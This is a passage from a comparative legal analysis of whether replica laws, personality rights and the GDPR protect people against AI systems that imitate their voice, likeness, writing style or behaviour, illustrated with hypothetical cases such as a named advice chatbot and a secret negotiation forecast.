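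Tennessee also makes people liable for distributing software whose "primary purpose or function" is to produce someone's photograph, voice or likeness without authorisation. Unlike the federal bill, this part of the act does not require the software to be available to the public, so it might apply to a developer who builds a voice clone for one client. It would not cover text emulations.

California passed two laws in 2024 that define a digital replica in nearly the same words as the federal bill: "readily identifiable as the voice or visual likeness of an individual". AB 2602 makes a clause in a contract for personal or professional services unenforceable if the clause allows a replica to do work the person would otherwise have done in person, it does not describe the intended uses reasonably specifically, and the person had neither a lawyer nor a union representing her in the deal. An actor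 can use this law against a studio that buried a replica clause in a long contract, but it does not give her a claim against a stranger who clones her without a contract.

AB 1836 imposes liability on anyone who "produces, distributes, or makes available" a replica of a dead personality's voice or likeness in an expressive audiovisual work or sound recording without consent. The minimum award is $10,000. The law is unusual in covering the making of a replica as well as its release, and living Californians have no equivalent protection.

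An amendment to Illinois's Right of Publicity Act took effect in January 2025. Its definition of a digital replica covers a new electronic representation of someone's "voice, image, or likeness" that is "fixed in a sound recording or audiovisual work", if a reasonable person would believe it imitates that individual. An avatar that speaks live and leaves no recording might not count as "fixed". The federal bill deals with this problem by including transmissions.

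People who object to text emulations have a better argument under the older part of the Illinois act, which dates from the 1990s, than under its amendment on AI. The older part restricts commercial use of a person's identity, which it defines as "any attribute of an individual that serves to identify that individual" to an ordinary viewer or listener. A columnist's habitual joke about trains might be such an attribute, although a company could point out that the definition does not mention readers.

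New York's 2024 contract law resembles AB 2602 and applies to a simulation that "a layperson would not be able to readily distinguish" from the real voice or likeness. Section 50-f of the state's Civil Rights Law has restricted replicas of dead performers since 2021, and in December 2025 the legislature brought its definition of a replica close to California's. A living New Yorker with no contract still depends on sections 50 and 51 of the same law, which Lehrman and Sage used against Lovo.

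The U.S. Senate bill would override some state-law claims about replicas in expressive works, but not claims that already existed on 2 January 2025. The California and Illinois laws took effect one day before that date, so the bill would not override them. It might override at least part of New York's December 2025 amendment. The bill would override only claims about voice and visual likeness, so a state could still pass a law on text emulations.

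### Denmark's bill

Denmark's culture minister, Zenia Stampe, presented a bill on 8 October 2026 that would ban sharing realistic digital imitations of someone's appearance and voice without consent. According to B.T.'s *Kulturminister vil forbyde at dele AI-kopier af personer* (2026), someone had turned a photograph from Stampe's own profile into a video in which she seemed to speak. The bill covers ordinary citizens as well as artists. Like the American laws, it targets sharing, so making an imitation without sharing it would remain lawful.

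Its wording might cover some movements. The 2025 draft protected a person's "personal, physical characteristics", which arguably include a distinctive walk. They might also include a gesture, if a realistic video reproduced it. But B.T. describes the October bill as covering appearance and voice, so a claim based on movement alone would be uncertain. Someone's manner of writing or reasoning is not a physical characteristic.

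Performers would get additional protection for their performances. The 2025 draft covered realistic digital imitations of the "artistic performance" of a performing artist or entertainer, as translated in *Copyright extension* (Teilmann-Lock, 2025). This provision comes closest of those discussed here to protecting a person's manner, because a comedian's timing and delivery are part of the performance. It would still be hard to apply to a chatbot that types new jokes in the comedian's style, since nobody is performing. It would not protect columnists, because they are not performing artists or entertainers.

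Denmark's bill allows satire, parody and political or social criticism, except for misinformation that poses serious dangers to others, according to Euronews' *Denmark introduces bill to protect people's faces and voices from deepfakes* (2026). Stampe concedes that the distinction will be hard to make and would leave it to the courts.

The European Commission found a more awkward problem in the earlier Danish draft, which required a likelihood of confusion, according to COMMUNIA (2026), an association that campaigns for the public domain. The EU's AI Act already requires labels on deepfakes. If a label prevents confusion, a company could escape the Danish law by complying with the AI Act. The right would then do little for someone who objects to being imitated at all. The American bill avoids this by ruling out disclaimers as a defence.

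The Danish bill is behind schedule. AEPO-ARTIS's *Danish proposal on digitally generated imitations* (2025), an unofficial translation of a 2025 draft, gave 31 March 2026 as the starting date. By January, the date had moved to July, according to the European Parliament's research service in EPRS (2026). The European Commission sent its comments on 3 February, according to its IP Helpdesk's *Denmark's proposed copyright rules on deepfakes* (2026). Stampe now hopes the law can start at the New Year, if parliament passes it.

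The government mainly wants to make platforms remove imitations quickly. The earlier draft would have done this by making imitations unlawful under national law, which brings them within the removal procedures of the EU's Digital Services Act, as EPRS explains. The draft provided for civil claims but not criminal penalties, according to Lindahl's *Denmark takes a stand against deepfakes*, so the injured person would have had to sue.

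### Why style was left out

The US Copyright Office considered protecting style before Congress wrote the current bill. In *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence, Part 1: Digital Replicas* (July 2024), the Office recommended a federal law against recordings and images that realistically but falsely depict an individual. The law would protect everyone, famous or not, and would cover distributing a replica but not creating one.

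Many artists told the U.S. Copyright Office that AI systems were producing work in their style on request. The Office took the complaint seriously but declined to recommend a right over style. Copyright has never protected style apart from particular works, and artists have always learned by borrowing from each other. The Office also thought existing law deals with some of the harm. An artist may have a copyright claim if a developer copies her works, and an unfair competition claim if a seller passes off an imitation as hers.

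These reasons are persuasive for painting and songwriting, where a style usually belongs to a whole school. They seem weaker for an emulation built to answer as one identifiable person, since it takes her opinions and the facts of her life as well as her style. Objecting that such a system speaks in her place is different from objecting that another columnist has learned to write like her. But a statute that separates the two would be difficult to write, and a bad one could make ordinary literary influence unlawful. Kozinski raised much the same concern in the Vanna White case.

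### Applying the laws to the five cases

The *talking avatar* is the only one of the five that these laws clearly address. Under the federal bill, the company would be liable both for the videos and for the product itself, because the product exists to produce replicas of one particular writer. An invented name and a prominent disclaimer would not protect the company. Tennessee and probably Illinois already give her similar claims. If she lives in California or New York, she has to rely mainly on the right of publicity, because those states' replica laws concern contracts and the dead. Even if she won completely, the company would only have to remove her face and voice. It could then sell the rest as the *named chatbot*, which the replica provisions do not cover, and she would have to sue over the use of her name.

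The public does not see or hear any part of the *private forecast*, and it would probably remain lawful under the federal bill even if the firm gave its model the negotiator's voice.

In the *workplace stand-in* case, the contract laws might help a woman whose former employer wants to use a video avatar of her. Suppose that, without advice from a lawyer or a union, she signed a contract that let the employer use her "digital likeness for business purposes". In California that clause is probably too vague to enforce. The laws would not affect a clause that let the employer train a text assistant on her emails, though the assistant might replace more of her work than the avatar would. It is also doubtful whether showing an avatar only to staff makes it available "to the public".

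The federal bill would let the builder of the *home-made chatbot* add his former friend's cloned voice and talk to it in private. If he posted recordings of the voice, he could owe her at least $5,000 for each one. He would owe nothing under the bill for posting the written conversations, however closely they resembled her.

### Protection after death

The replica laws protect the dead more than data protection law does. The GDPR does not apply to dead people's data, although EU countries may make their own rules. Denmark, for example, protects the data for ten years after death. Rights over a voice or likeness can last much longer.

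| Law | How long it lasts after death | What it protects |
|---|---|---|
| Tennessee | 10 years, then until two years pass without commercial use | Name, photograph, voice and likeness |
| California | 70 years | Name, voice, signature, photograph and likeness, if they had commercial value at death or because of it |
| Illinois | 50 years | Identity, including digital replicas |
| New York | 40 years | Commercially valuable identities, and replicas of performers |
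| NO FAKES Act (bill) | 10 years, renewable five years at a time up to 70 | Voice and visual likeness |
| Denmark (earlier draft) | 50 years | Physical characteristics and artistic performances |

The renewal rule in the U.S. Senate bill favours entertainers. To renew the right, heirs must show authorised public use of the voice or likeness in the previous two years. The committee added that a recording on commercial sale is enough. A singer's estate could therefore keep renewing as long as her albums sell, while a schoolteacher's family would probably lose the right after ten years.

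Heirs also decide whether to allow a replica. The bill lets a person leave this right to someone in her will, so she could choose a relative who shares her dislike of replicas. It does not let her prohibit them permanently, and her heirs could license one soon after she dies.

These laws give the dead little protection against text emulations. If a company sells a chatbot under a famous dead novelist's name, her estate may have a publicity claim in some states, for the same reasons a living writer would. A start-up that builds private chatbots from the messages of dead people who were never famous faces little risk under the laws in the table, as long as the chatbots produce only text.

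## Do personality rights in other countries reach further?

German, Italian and Chinese courts can protect a person against a product even if it copies neither her face nor her voice. The new American replica laws don't offer this protection. The courts rely on personality rights, which protect dignity and so belong to ordinary people as well as celebrities.

This breadth makes outcomes harder to predict. Unlike California's statute, a general personality right has no complete list of what it protects. A judge asks whether the defendant has interfered with someone's personality, then weighs that person's interest against the defendant's freedom to speak, trade or gather information. Most of these countries also have specific rights over names and pictures, and the general right covers what those leave out.

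### Germany and the catalogued personality

Germany's general personality right rests on Article 1(1) of its constitution, the Basic Law, which protects human dignity, and Article 2(1), which protects the free development of one's personality. The Federal Constitutional Court applied both in its *Order of the First Senate of 16 July 1969* (1969), known as the microcensus decision, after authorities fined a woman in Bavaria 100 marks for refusing to answer the 60 questions of an official survey. The court declared that the state would violate human dignity by forcing people into the "registration and cataloguing of their entire personality", even for anonymous statistics. It nevertheless upheld the disputed questions about holidays, because where someone had stayed and how she had travelled did not belong to the innermost part of her private life.

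The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983), on a planned national census, went further. The judges worried that computers could combine data from different sources into "partial or practically complete personality profiles" whose accuracy and use the person could not control. They also reasoned that people who cannot tell what others know about them may stop doing anything unusual. They therefore recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets individuals decide how others use their personal data. The court upheld most of the census but struck down rules that let officials compare the answers with civil registers and pass individual records to other authorities. It also held that nobody has absolute control over their data, because information about a person reflects her dealings with other people.

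Both judgments restrict the state, so a private firm that compiles a complete profile of someone does not violate them directly. The person has to sue under sections 823 and 1004 of the Civil Code, which provide for damages and injunctions. Civil courts interpret those sections in light of the constitution, and because the firm has constitutional rights too, they have to balance its rights against the person's. According to the Federal Constitutional Court (2019), the balance depends partly on how unequal the parties are and whether the person could have avoided dealing with the company. A company that dominates an essential service may face duties almost as strict as the state's.

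The 2019 decision also contains the passage that best fits the private forecast. The court described informational self-determination as protection against third parties who use a person's data in opaque ways to attribute to her characteristics or profiles that she cannot control and that significantly affect her development and equal participation in society. This protection doesn't require an audience or a sale, though a claim under the American right of publicity usually requires both.

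The negotiator could still lose. The man who brought the 2019 case objected to old articles about his crime in an online press archive, so the court did not apply its passage on profiling to him. The court also said that private parties are free to gather and use information for their own purposes. Reading an opponent's public posts before a negotiation is normal preparation, and a firm could surely have an employee write a memo about them. Her claim would be stronger if the model inferred something intimate, such as an illness, or if the firm were a large bank deciding whether to lend to her.

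### Words the person never said

German law is more helpful against the named chatbot. In 1976 the Christian Democrats in Baden-Württemberg gave their campaign speakers a model speech claiming that Erhard Eppler, the regional leader of the Social Democrats, wanted to test the economy's resilience. Eppler said he had never suggested this. The remark did not damage his reputation, so defamation law did not help him. But the Federal Constitutional Court held in *Judgment of the First Senate of 3 June 1980* (1980) that a falsely attributed statement can infringe the personality right if it impairs someone's "self-defined social image". Courts must judge this by how the person sees herself, not by how others see her.

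Eppler lost because he could not prove that he had never made the remark. The writer in the named chatbot case would find that easier to prove, since the company's records would show that a model had written the answers. The company probably couldn't argue in its defence that the advice was what readers would expect from her, because *Eppler* leaves that judgement to her. A prominent notice that she had said none of it would be a better defence. It is unclear whether a company "attributes" statements to someone if it tells every customer that they are simulated. She could still object to the company using her name to sell the product.

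Other German decisions also penalise invented speech. In *BVerfGE 34, 269* (1973), the Federal Constitutional Court upheld damages for Princess Soraya, the former wife of the Shah of Iran, after a weekly paper printed an interview with her that never took place. The Federal Constitutional Court (1998) ruled for an artist whom critics had described as a Scientologist. It held that falsely portraying someone as a member of a group can infringe their personality right if the membership matters to their personality and harms their public image. An emulation that falsely told customers its subject belonged to a political party could also infringe that right.

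The right can also protect private writing that is too ordinary for copyright. In a 1950s decision, translated by the University of Texas School of Law, a German civil court accepted that people need protection for their own notes even if the notes lack the intellectual form that copyright requires. Most chat messages probably lack it too. But the court was concerned with publication, so the decision would help the former friend in the home-made chatbot case mainly if the builder let other people read her messages.

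Italian courts treat misrepresenting someone's views or character as a separate wrong, an infringement of the right to personal identity. In 1974 a judge in Rome ruled for a man and a woman who supported divorce but whose photograph had appeared on posters opposing it. In 1985 Italy's highest civil court ruled for Umberto Veronesi, a cancer specialist. He had told an interviewer that all cigarettes were harmful, while conceding that some were less so, and a tobacco company used the concession in an advertisement for light cigarettes. The court held that people have an interest in others not distorting their intellectual, political, religious or professional outlook. In 1994 the Italian Constitutional Court described the right to personal identity as a right to be oneself.

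The accuracy of an emulation therefore matters in Italy in a way it does not under the American right of publicity. If the named chatbot recommended a diet that the writer had spent years criticising, she would have a strong claim under the right to personal identity. If it represented her views faithfully, she would have to rely mainly on her separate right over her name, even though an accurate emulation may be what she objects to. The right to personal identity also fits the private forecast poorly, because it concerns how a person appears to society and the firm shows its model to nobody. A criminal offence that Italy created in 2025 has a gap similar to the one in the American replica laws. It covers harm caused by spreading deceptive AI-made images, videos or voices, but does not mention text.

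### China's AI companion case

China's Civil Code, in force since 2021, has a book on personality rights. It protects names, likenesses, reputation and privacy, applies the rules on likeness to voices, and adds a general right based on personal freedom and dignity. Earlier law restricted the use of someone's portrait for profit. The code forbids making or publishing a likeness without consent, whether or not it is for profit.

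The Beijing Internet Court applied these rules to a product that resembled an emulation. A Shanghai company's bookkeeping app let users create an "AI companion", choose its name, picture and relationship to them (such as boyfriend or mother), and chat with it. Many users based their companions on the same television presenter. The company's software then sorted these companions by identity and recommended the presenter's character to other users.

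The app also had a "training" feature. According to the Beijing Internet Court's *Top Ten Typical Cases in Five Categories*, users uploaded phrases, photographs and animated images that suited the character. Some users reviewed this material, and software screened and sorted it into a collection for that character. The app chose from the collection during conversations to suit the topic and the presenter's persona, so that users would feel they were talking to him.

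The presenter sued over his name, his likeness and his general personality right. The company replied that users had chosen the name, uploaded the pictures and done the training. It also pointed out that its terms banned infringement and that it had deleted the companion when he complained. The Beijing Internet Court rejected this "technology neutrality" defence and treated the company as a provider of the infringing content, because it had designed the rules and algorithms that made the character work. The court ordered the company to apologise and pay 203,000 yuan, roughly $30,000, for economic loss, expenses and mental distress. The company appealed and then withdrew the appeal. China Justice Observer reports that China's Supreme People's Court publicised the case in April 2022.

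This is the closest precedent for behavioural emulation among the cases discussed so far. The court's summary lists "personality characteristics" alongside name and likeness as things that personality rights protect. According to American Legal Blogger's *Beijing Internet Court Published Model AI-Related Cases (Part II)* (2026), the court found that copying the presenter's overall personality, including his name and picture, infringed his rights over both. Letting users have lifelike interactions with a character so closely associated with him also infringed his general personality right. The simulated conversation was therefore a wrong in itself, whereas Angwin's complaint against Grammarly's owner depends on the use of names.

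The precedent is limited, though, because the app showed the presenter's name and face, so the court did not have to decide whether his manner alone would have been enough. The app also used material that fans thought suited him, rather than predicting his opinions. A modern language model trained on years of his interviews might imitate him far better without showing his picture. Someone less famous might find it harder to show that users associated an unnamed character with her.

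The named chatbot would probably infringe the writer's rights in China, even if it didn't use her picture. The case offers little guidance on the private forecast, because the app was open to the public. The negotiator would have a stronger claim under the Personal Information Protection Law, China's main data protection statute. It lets firms make reasonable use of information that a person has already made public unless she refuses, which the negotiator wouldn't know to do if the firm kept its forecast secret. If the use has a major effect on her rights, the firm needs her consent.

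Chinese courts have also ruled on AI imitations of voices and faces. A voice actor called Yin found that a platform was selling a synthetic version of her voice. The Beijing Internet Court decided her case on 23 April 2024, according to WIPO (2025), the UN agency for intellectual property. *China's first AI-generated voice infringement case upheld* (CIPLawyer, 2024) reports that the court extended voice rights to AI-generated voices that people can identify. The Supreme People's Court named it a "typical case" in May 2025, which the National Law Review compares to an American court marking a decision as precedential. In March 2026 the Beijing Internet Court ruled for an actress whose face two companies had put on a character in a short drama (Cao, 2026, *Beijing Internet Court sides with actress in AI dispute*). That ruling concerned her image rights, so it adds little for someone who objects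 to a text emulation.

### China's cloned colleagues and new rules

In spring 2026, AI stand-ins for workers became a public controversy in China. A gaming and media company in Shandong province trained an AI avatar on a former employee's chat logs, documents and decision-making habits to do his job, according to Caixin's *Chinese Firm Uses Employee Data to Build AI Worker, Stoking Job Security Debate* (2026). *AI clones spark debate on workplace ethics* (Hou, 2026) quotes the greeting shown to the employee's former colleagues, which introduced the system as his digital avatar and invited questions.

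A developer had already published a free tool for doing this, colleague.skill, on 30 March. It builds a replica of a departing colleague from chat logs, work documents, emails and screenshots. According to City News Service's *The Employee Quit But Her AI Clone Didn't*, the developer promised to reproduce the colleague's personality as well as her technical knowledge.

Lawyers see two possible claims for the former employee. An AI-generated voice or style that people recognise as hers may infringe her personality rights, according to Caixin's *When Employees Leave, Their AI Clones Carry On Working* (2026). The employer may also have broken the Personal Information Protection Law, which allows it to process staff data without consent only if this is necessary for managing staff. Managing someone who has left seems unlikely to require a copy of her. Caixin says the main obstacle is proving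 that the company trained a model on her data in particular. This would be easier against the Shandong company, which announced whose avatar it was, than against an employer that called its tool "Sales Assistant".

People have made similar "skills" that imitate the dead. The OECD's *Unauthorized AI Clone of Zhang Xuefeng Sparks Legal and Ethical Controversy* (2026) describes one based on a well-known educator, whose company began an investigation. The Civil Code lets close relatives sue over the name, likeness, reputation or privacy of someone who has died, but it would less clearly cover an emulation that only reproduced Zhang's style of advice.

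The Chinese government issued rules on human-like AI in April 2026, and they took effect on 15 July. According to City-Yuwa's Japanese translation, *人工知能擬人化インタラクティブサービス管理暫定弁法* (2026), they apply to services offered to the public that imitate a natural person's character traits, thinking patterns and communication style in continuing emotional interaction. This is almost a definition of behavioural emulation, but the rules mainly protect users. The authorities were worried about emotional dependency and the exploitation of vulnerable people, according to Latham & Watkins. Providers must tell users that they are talking to an AI and remind them of the time after every two hours of continuous use. They must not offer minors virtual partners or relatives.

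No article requires a provider to ask permission from the person it imitates. That person would have to rely on the provider's general duties to use lawfully sourced training data and not to generate content that infringes others' rights. The rules also exclude work assistants and question-and-answer services without continuing emotional interaction. This exempts most workplace stand-ins, and perhaps the named chatbot if it only gives advice.

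A second set of rules, still in draft, would require explicit consent before anyone uses a person's likeness, voice or other personal data to create a digital human, according to China Daily's *Draft rules to regulate digital human services*. However, CTILS's *Analysis of China’s Draft Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026) quotes a definition that covers virtual images "simulating human appearance" and mentions personality only as one of several features such an image may have. The draft would therefore cover the talking avatar but not the named chatbot. The consultation closed on 6 May 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Cybersecurity regulation in Administrative Measures for Digital Virtual Human Information Services* (2026).

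### Indian court orders on manner and style

Indian judges have gone furthest in explicitly protecting a person's manner. In 2023 the actor Anil Kapoor asked the Delhi High Court to protect his manner of speaking and his gestures along with his name, voice and image, and the court temporarily barred the misuse of any aspect of his persona. In 2024 the Bombay High Court protected the singer Arijit Singh's vocal style, vocal technique and manner of singing against AI voice tools. Verma (2026) writes in *Borrowed Clothes* that a film star, cricketer or television personality brings such a complaint to the Delhi court almost every week.

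These orders carry less weight than their wording suggests. Judges usually grant them at the first hearing, often before the defendants have appeared, and many defendants are anonymous sellers who never appear. When defendants are absent, nobody argues that a style of speech belongs to a whole profession, or that the order would stop lawful satire. Parliament has not settled these questions either, since no statute creates personality rights by name.

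Judges have been more cautious when they hear or anticipate the other side's arguments. In *Digital Collectibles v. Galactus* (2023), several cricketers tried to stop a fantasy sports company from using their names and statistics on digital player cards. After hearing both sides, a Delhi court refused a temporary order, partly because the information was already public. In 2024 the same court protected the actor Jackie Shroff against several sellers but declined to block a YouTuber's video of him without first hearing from the YouTuber, because of the risk to free expression.

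A famous Indian writer could probably get a quick court order against the named chatbot, and she could ask for it to cover her manner of writing. An obscure writer might have more difficulty, because the courts have developed these rights mainly for celebrities with commercial interests. *Rethinking Personality Rights In Age Of Non-Commercial Deepfakes* (Chaurasia, 2026) discusses fakes that are not made for money. The reasoning in *Digital Collectibles* would favour the firm in the private forecast, because the firm also relies on public information.

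### Passing off in the United Kingdom and Australia

Neither the United Kingdom nor Australia has a general personality right. If a company exploits someone's identity, that person usually has to sue for passing off, a claim that traders developed against rivals who sold goods as the traders' own. The person must prove that they have goodwill, meaning a reputation that attracts customers, and that the company damaged it by misleading the public.

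In English law, a claim for passing off works well for celebrities whose fans believe a false endorsement. The racing driver Eddie Irvine won in 2002 against a radio station that had altered a photograph of him holding a phone so that he seemed to be holding a radio. In 2015 the singer Rihanna stopped the clothes shop Topshop from selling a T-shirt with her picture on it, but only because customers were likely to think she had approved it. The Court of Appeal said that English law gave her no right over her image as such.

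An older case is much closer to the named chatbot. In the 1990s the *Evening Standard* published spoof diaries of Alan Clark, a politician famous for his real ones, under a heading with his name and photograph. An introduction said that a journalist had imagined the entries. Clark won in 1998, both for passing off and under a copyright rule against falsely naming someone as an author. The judge found that many readers would miss the explanation and think Clark was the author. A company selling "Ask Jane Smith" would therefore need a disclaimer as prominent as her name. But she would probably lose if customers clearly understood that she had nothing to do with the product. A disclaimer would not defeat an American publicity claim.

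In late 2026 Kate Winslet, Cate Blanchett and Ian McKellen signed an open letter asking for stronger protection in the form of "personality rights", according to TechRadar's *Actors assemble to demand 'urgent' AI deepfake action*. The campaign concerns deepfakes, so a law written to meet its demands could protect faces and voices without covering text emulations.

Australian consumer law also bans misleading conduct in trade, and a claimant does not need goodwill to sue. In 1989 Paul Hogan, the star of *Crocodile Dundee*, won a case over a shoe advertisement in which another actor parodied the film's knife scene. The court accepted that viewers would think Hogan had agreed to the advertisement, even though it did not show his face or name. Imitating a person's recognisable manner can therefore support a claim, but again only if the imitation misleads people.

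The private forecast misleads no customers, so passing off does not apply to it in either country. In Australia, however, people have been able to sue over serious invasions of privacy since June 2025. These include misusing someone's information, which can mean collecting or using it without publishing it. The negotiator would have to show that the invasion was serious, that the firm acted intentionally or recklessly, and that she could reasonably expect privacy. That expectation would be hard to show if the firm had used only her public posts, although she could argue that she never expected anyone to combine them into a model of her.

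## Does the GDPR allow someone to build a model of you?

The GDPR covers almost anything a business does with personal data on a computer, including collecting and storing them. It therefore applies while someone is gathering material and building an emulation, which the right of publicity and the replica laws mostly don't cover. The negotiator would not have to show that the firm misled anyone, published anything or seriously invaded her privacy. The GDPR does not forbid emulations, but the controller needs a lawful reason for using the data and has to follow a set of duties.

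Suppose a supermarket chain in Rotterdam is about to negotiate milk prices with a dairy cooperative. An analyst collects four thousand public posts by the cooperative's head of sales, builds an emulation of her and asks it how she would react to various offers. The chain tells nobody about the emulation, which predicts that she will concede early to avoid a quarrel.

The GDPR can also apply to a firm in Chicago that builds a model of someone in the EU. Article 3(2)(b) covers firms outside the EU that monitor people's behaviour within it, and recital 24, part of the regulation's explanatory preamble, mentions profiling people to predict their preferences, behaviours and attitudes. The United Kingdom kept a version of the GDPR after leaving the EU, so most of this analysis holds there too, although newer rulings of the EU's Court of Justice do not bind British courts.

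### Are the posts, the predictions and the model personal data?

A person's public posts are personal data under the GDPR. Article 4(1) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, with no exception for public information. In a 2008 case about Finnish tax records, the Court of Justice held that data protection law still covers information the media have already published.

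It is less clear whether the prediction that she avoids quarrels is personal data, because she never wrote it. Two rulings support different answers. In *YS* (2014), applicants for Dutch residence permits asked to see the internal memos in which officials had analysed their cases. The Court held that the facts about the applicants were personal data but the legal analysis was not, because it was about how the law applied to them and they could not check it for accuracy as they could a fact. In *Nowak* (2017), a trainee accountant who had failed an exam asked for his script. The Court held that his answers and the examiner's comments were both personal data, because opinions and assessments count if their content, purpose or effect links them to a particular person. It added that exam answers can reflect a candidate's "thought processes, and judgment", which the builder of an emulation hopes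 to find in someone's posts.

A forecast of the negotiator's behaviour is much more like the examiner's comments than the legal analysis, because it is about her and the chain made it to deal with her. *YS* might still protect the parts of the chain's file that describe its own plan, such as a recommendation to open at two cents below last year's price. It probably wouldn't protect a note that she gives way when people raise their voices, because that describes her.

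Information is personal data only if someone can identify the person it is about. In *EDPS v SRB* (2025), an EU agency had collected comments from shareholders of a failed Spanish bank, replaced their names with codes and sent the comments to the consultancy Deloitte. The Court held that opinions are closely linked to the people who express them. The coded comments remain personal data for the agency, which holds the key, but may not be personal data for a recipient with no realistic way of finding out who wrote them. This distinction might help a contractor that trains an emulation on a coded archive without knowing whose it is, but it does not help the supermarket chain, which knows whom it is modelling.

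How easily this applies depends on how the emulation is built. Prompts and retrieval databases store the negotiator's posts in readable form, so they clearly contain personal data. Machine-written summaries of her are like an examiner's comments, and the vectors relate to her as long as they stay linked to her text.

A fine-tuned adapter is harder to classify. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, considered such models in Opinion 28/2024 and rejected the idea that a model is anonymous merely because nobody can read its weights. To count as anonymous, a model that was not designed to provide information about the people in its training data must meet two conditions. Both the risk that someone could extract their data from the model and the risk that a user could obtain it through ordinary questions, even by accident, must be insignificant.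 The assessment must consider all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use.

The board concluded, however, that models designed to reproduce particular people cannot be anonymous, and gave the example of a model fine-tuned on someone's recordings to mimic her voice. An adapter trained to write as the negotiator would is hard to distinguish from this example. The adapter may capture her style better than her opinions, but the voice model in the board's example need not contain any facts about the speaker either.

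This is the regulators' view, and the Court of Justice has not confirmed it for an emulation. Hamburg's data protection authority argued in 2024 that large language models do not store personal data, because they hold only fragments of words and the mathematical relations between them. Even on that view, the posts used to train a model and the answers it produces can still be personal data. The argument would therefore help the chain defend keeping the adapter, but not building or using it.

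### Profiling is regulated, not banned

Article 4(4) defines profiling as automated processing that uses personal data to evaluate aspects of a person, in particular to analyse or predict things such as work performance, preferences, reliability or behaviour. The private forecast fits this definition closely. It is less clear whether an emulation made only for conversation "evaluates" anyone. A court might say that the home-made chatbot imitates the former friend without assessing her, although that would be harder to say if its owner asked it whether she had ever liked him.

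Classifying a model of someone as profiling has fewer consequences than people often expect. The GDPR does not prohibit profiling in general. A controller who profiles someone needs a lawful basis, as for any other processing, and the person can object under Article 21. Article 22, which the next section covers, restricts certain decisions that a machine makes without meaningful human involvement. An emulation that does not count as profiling is still processing, so the builder has almost all the same duties.

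### Does the firm have a lawful basis?

Article 6 lists six lawful bases. The chain has not asked for consent, and the negotiator has not requested the forecast as a step towards a contract. The chain has no legal duty to model her and no public task to perform, and the forecast is not needed to protect anyone's life. That leaves Article 6(1)(f), which allows processing that is necessary for a legitimate interest unless the person's own interests override it.

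The test has three steps. First, the chain must identify a legitimate interest, which should be easy. Getting a better price for milk is a normal commercial aim, and in a 2024 case about a Dutch tennis association that had sold its members' details to sponsors, the Court of Justice accepted that a purely commercial interest can qualify if it is lawful.

The chain must then show that the processing is necessary, meaning that no less intrusive method would achieve the aim as effectively. Park and colleagues' models stayed nearly as accurate with much shorter interviews, so the chain would struggle to justify collecting everything. The models also failed to predict individual choices in games played for real money, which is the closest the study comes to a negotiation. If an emulation does not predict how someone bargains, it is hardly necessary for bargaining with her. A more accurate model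 would make necessity easier to show, but it would also give the chain more power over her, which counts against the chain in the last step.

The last step is to balance the chain's interest against hers. Opinion 28/2024 lists relevant factors including where the data came from, the relationship between the two parties, whether the person realises her data are online and how else the model might be used. The chain could point out that the posts are public and that negotiators have always studied each other. She could answer that a person who jokes with friends about being broke does not expect a buyer to use the joke to estimate how long she can hold out. A forecast based on her interviews with the trade press would probably pass the balancing test, but a model of everything she has posted since university probably would not. No court has yet decided where the limit is.

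*A Private Law Framework for Personal AI Replicas* (Jurcys, Kozuka and Fenwick, 2026) counts data protection among the areas of law that give only partial and fragmented guidance on emulations. For example, the balancing test applies to every emulation that relies on Article 6(1)(f), but a careful lawyer could still advise two similar firms differently.

The seller of the *named chatbot* has a weaker case under the same test. It also has a commercial interest, but it could ask the writer for permission and offer to pay her. In the tennis case, the Court suggested that the association could have asked its members before passing on their details. Removing the writer's name would not solve the problem, because the company would still have used her personal data to build the product. Under the American right of publicity, removing the name would often be enough. The company behind the *talking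 avatar* needs a lawful basis for the same reasons, and it also needs one to use her photographs and recordings. Both companies might rely on exemptions for journalism or artistic expression, which a later section discusses.

Consent is the natural legal basis for emulating someone who wants to be emulated, but Pistilli and Trevelin (2025), in *Can AI be Consentful?*, doubt that it can be properly informed. An actor who agrees to a synthetic voice for audiobooks cannot foresee every sentence it might speak, and the same model could produce a political endorsement or financial advice. Their objection is convincing when a consent form permits "AI uses" in general. It is weaker when someone consents to an emulation that answers customers' questions about one product for a year, because the GDPR requires consent to be specific and the builder could limit the system accordingly.

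### Reusing the model, telling her and getting her right

Suppose the negotiator later applies for a job at the supermarket chain, and the personnel department considers using the emulation to assess her. Article 5(1)(b) lets controllers collect personal data only for specified purposes and forbids reusing it in ways incompatible with them. Article 6(4) lists factors for judging compatibility, including the link between the old and new purposes, the nature of the data and the possible consequences for the person. Using a bargaining model to assess a job applicant seems incompatible, since the two purposes are only weakly linked and she could be denied the job as a result.

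The chain's biggest difficulty may be that the forecast is secret. When a controller gets someone's data from another source, Article 14 requires it to tell her who it is, what it is doing with the data, on what lawful basis, and where it got the data, normally within a month. One exception covers cases where informing people would take disproportionate effort. A company that has scraped millions of accounts can try to rely on this, although Poland's data protection authority rejected the argument in 2019 from a firm that had collected millions of records from public registers and objected to the cost of postage. The argument would be harder for the chain to make, because it only has to inform one person and is already exchanging emails with her.

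The controller has a better argument under another part of the same exception, which applies when telling the person would seriously impair the aim of the processing. A forecast may be much less useful if she knows about it and changes her tactics. But almost anyone who profiles people secretly could say the same, so a court would have good reason to read the exception narrowly. Even where the exception applies, the controller must protect the person in other ways, for instance by publishing a general notice that it models the people it negotiates with.

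In *Mousse* (2025), the Court of Justice held that a company cannot use a legitimate interest as its lawful basis for processing data if it did not disclose that interest when collecting the data. The case concerned a French railway company that required customers to state whether they were "Monsieur" or "Madame". The customers had given the company their data directly, so the ruling concerned Article 13 rather than Article 14, which covers data obtained from other sources. The reasoning seems to apply to Article 14 too, because that article also requires the controller to disclose the interest, but the Court has not yet applied it to such data.

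Article 5(1)(d) requires personal data to be accurate, which is hard to apply to a prediction because nobody can check it until the negotiation takes place. The Court held in *Nowak* that accuracy depends on the purpose of the data, so an exam script full of mistakes is an accurate record of what the candidate knew. By the same reasoning, a note that "the model gives a 60% chance that she concedes" may be accurate even if she does not concede. But "she concedes under pressure" is a claim about her, and under Article 16 she could ask the chain to correct it or could add her own statement. An emulation tends to produce such claims because it answers in the first person and without probabilities.

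### What the posts reveal without saying it

Article 9 prohibits processing data that reveal someone's ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs or trade union membership, as well as data about health, sex life or sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. A legitimate interest is not one of the exceptions.

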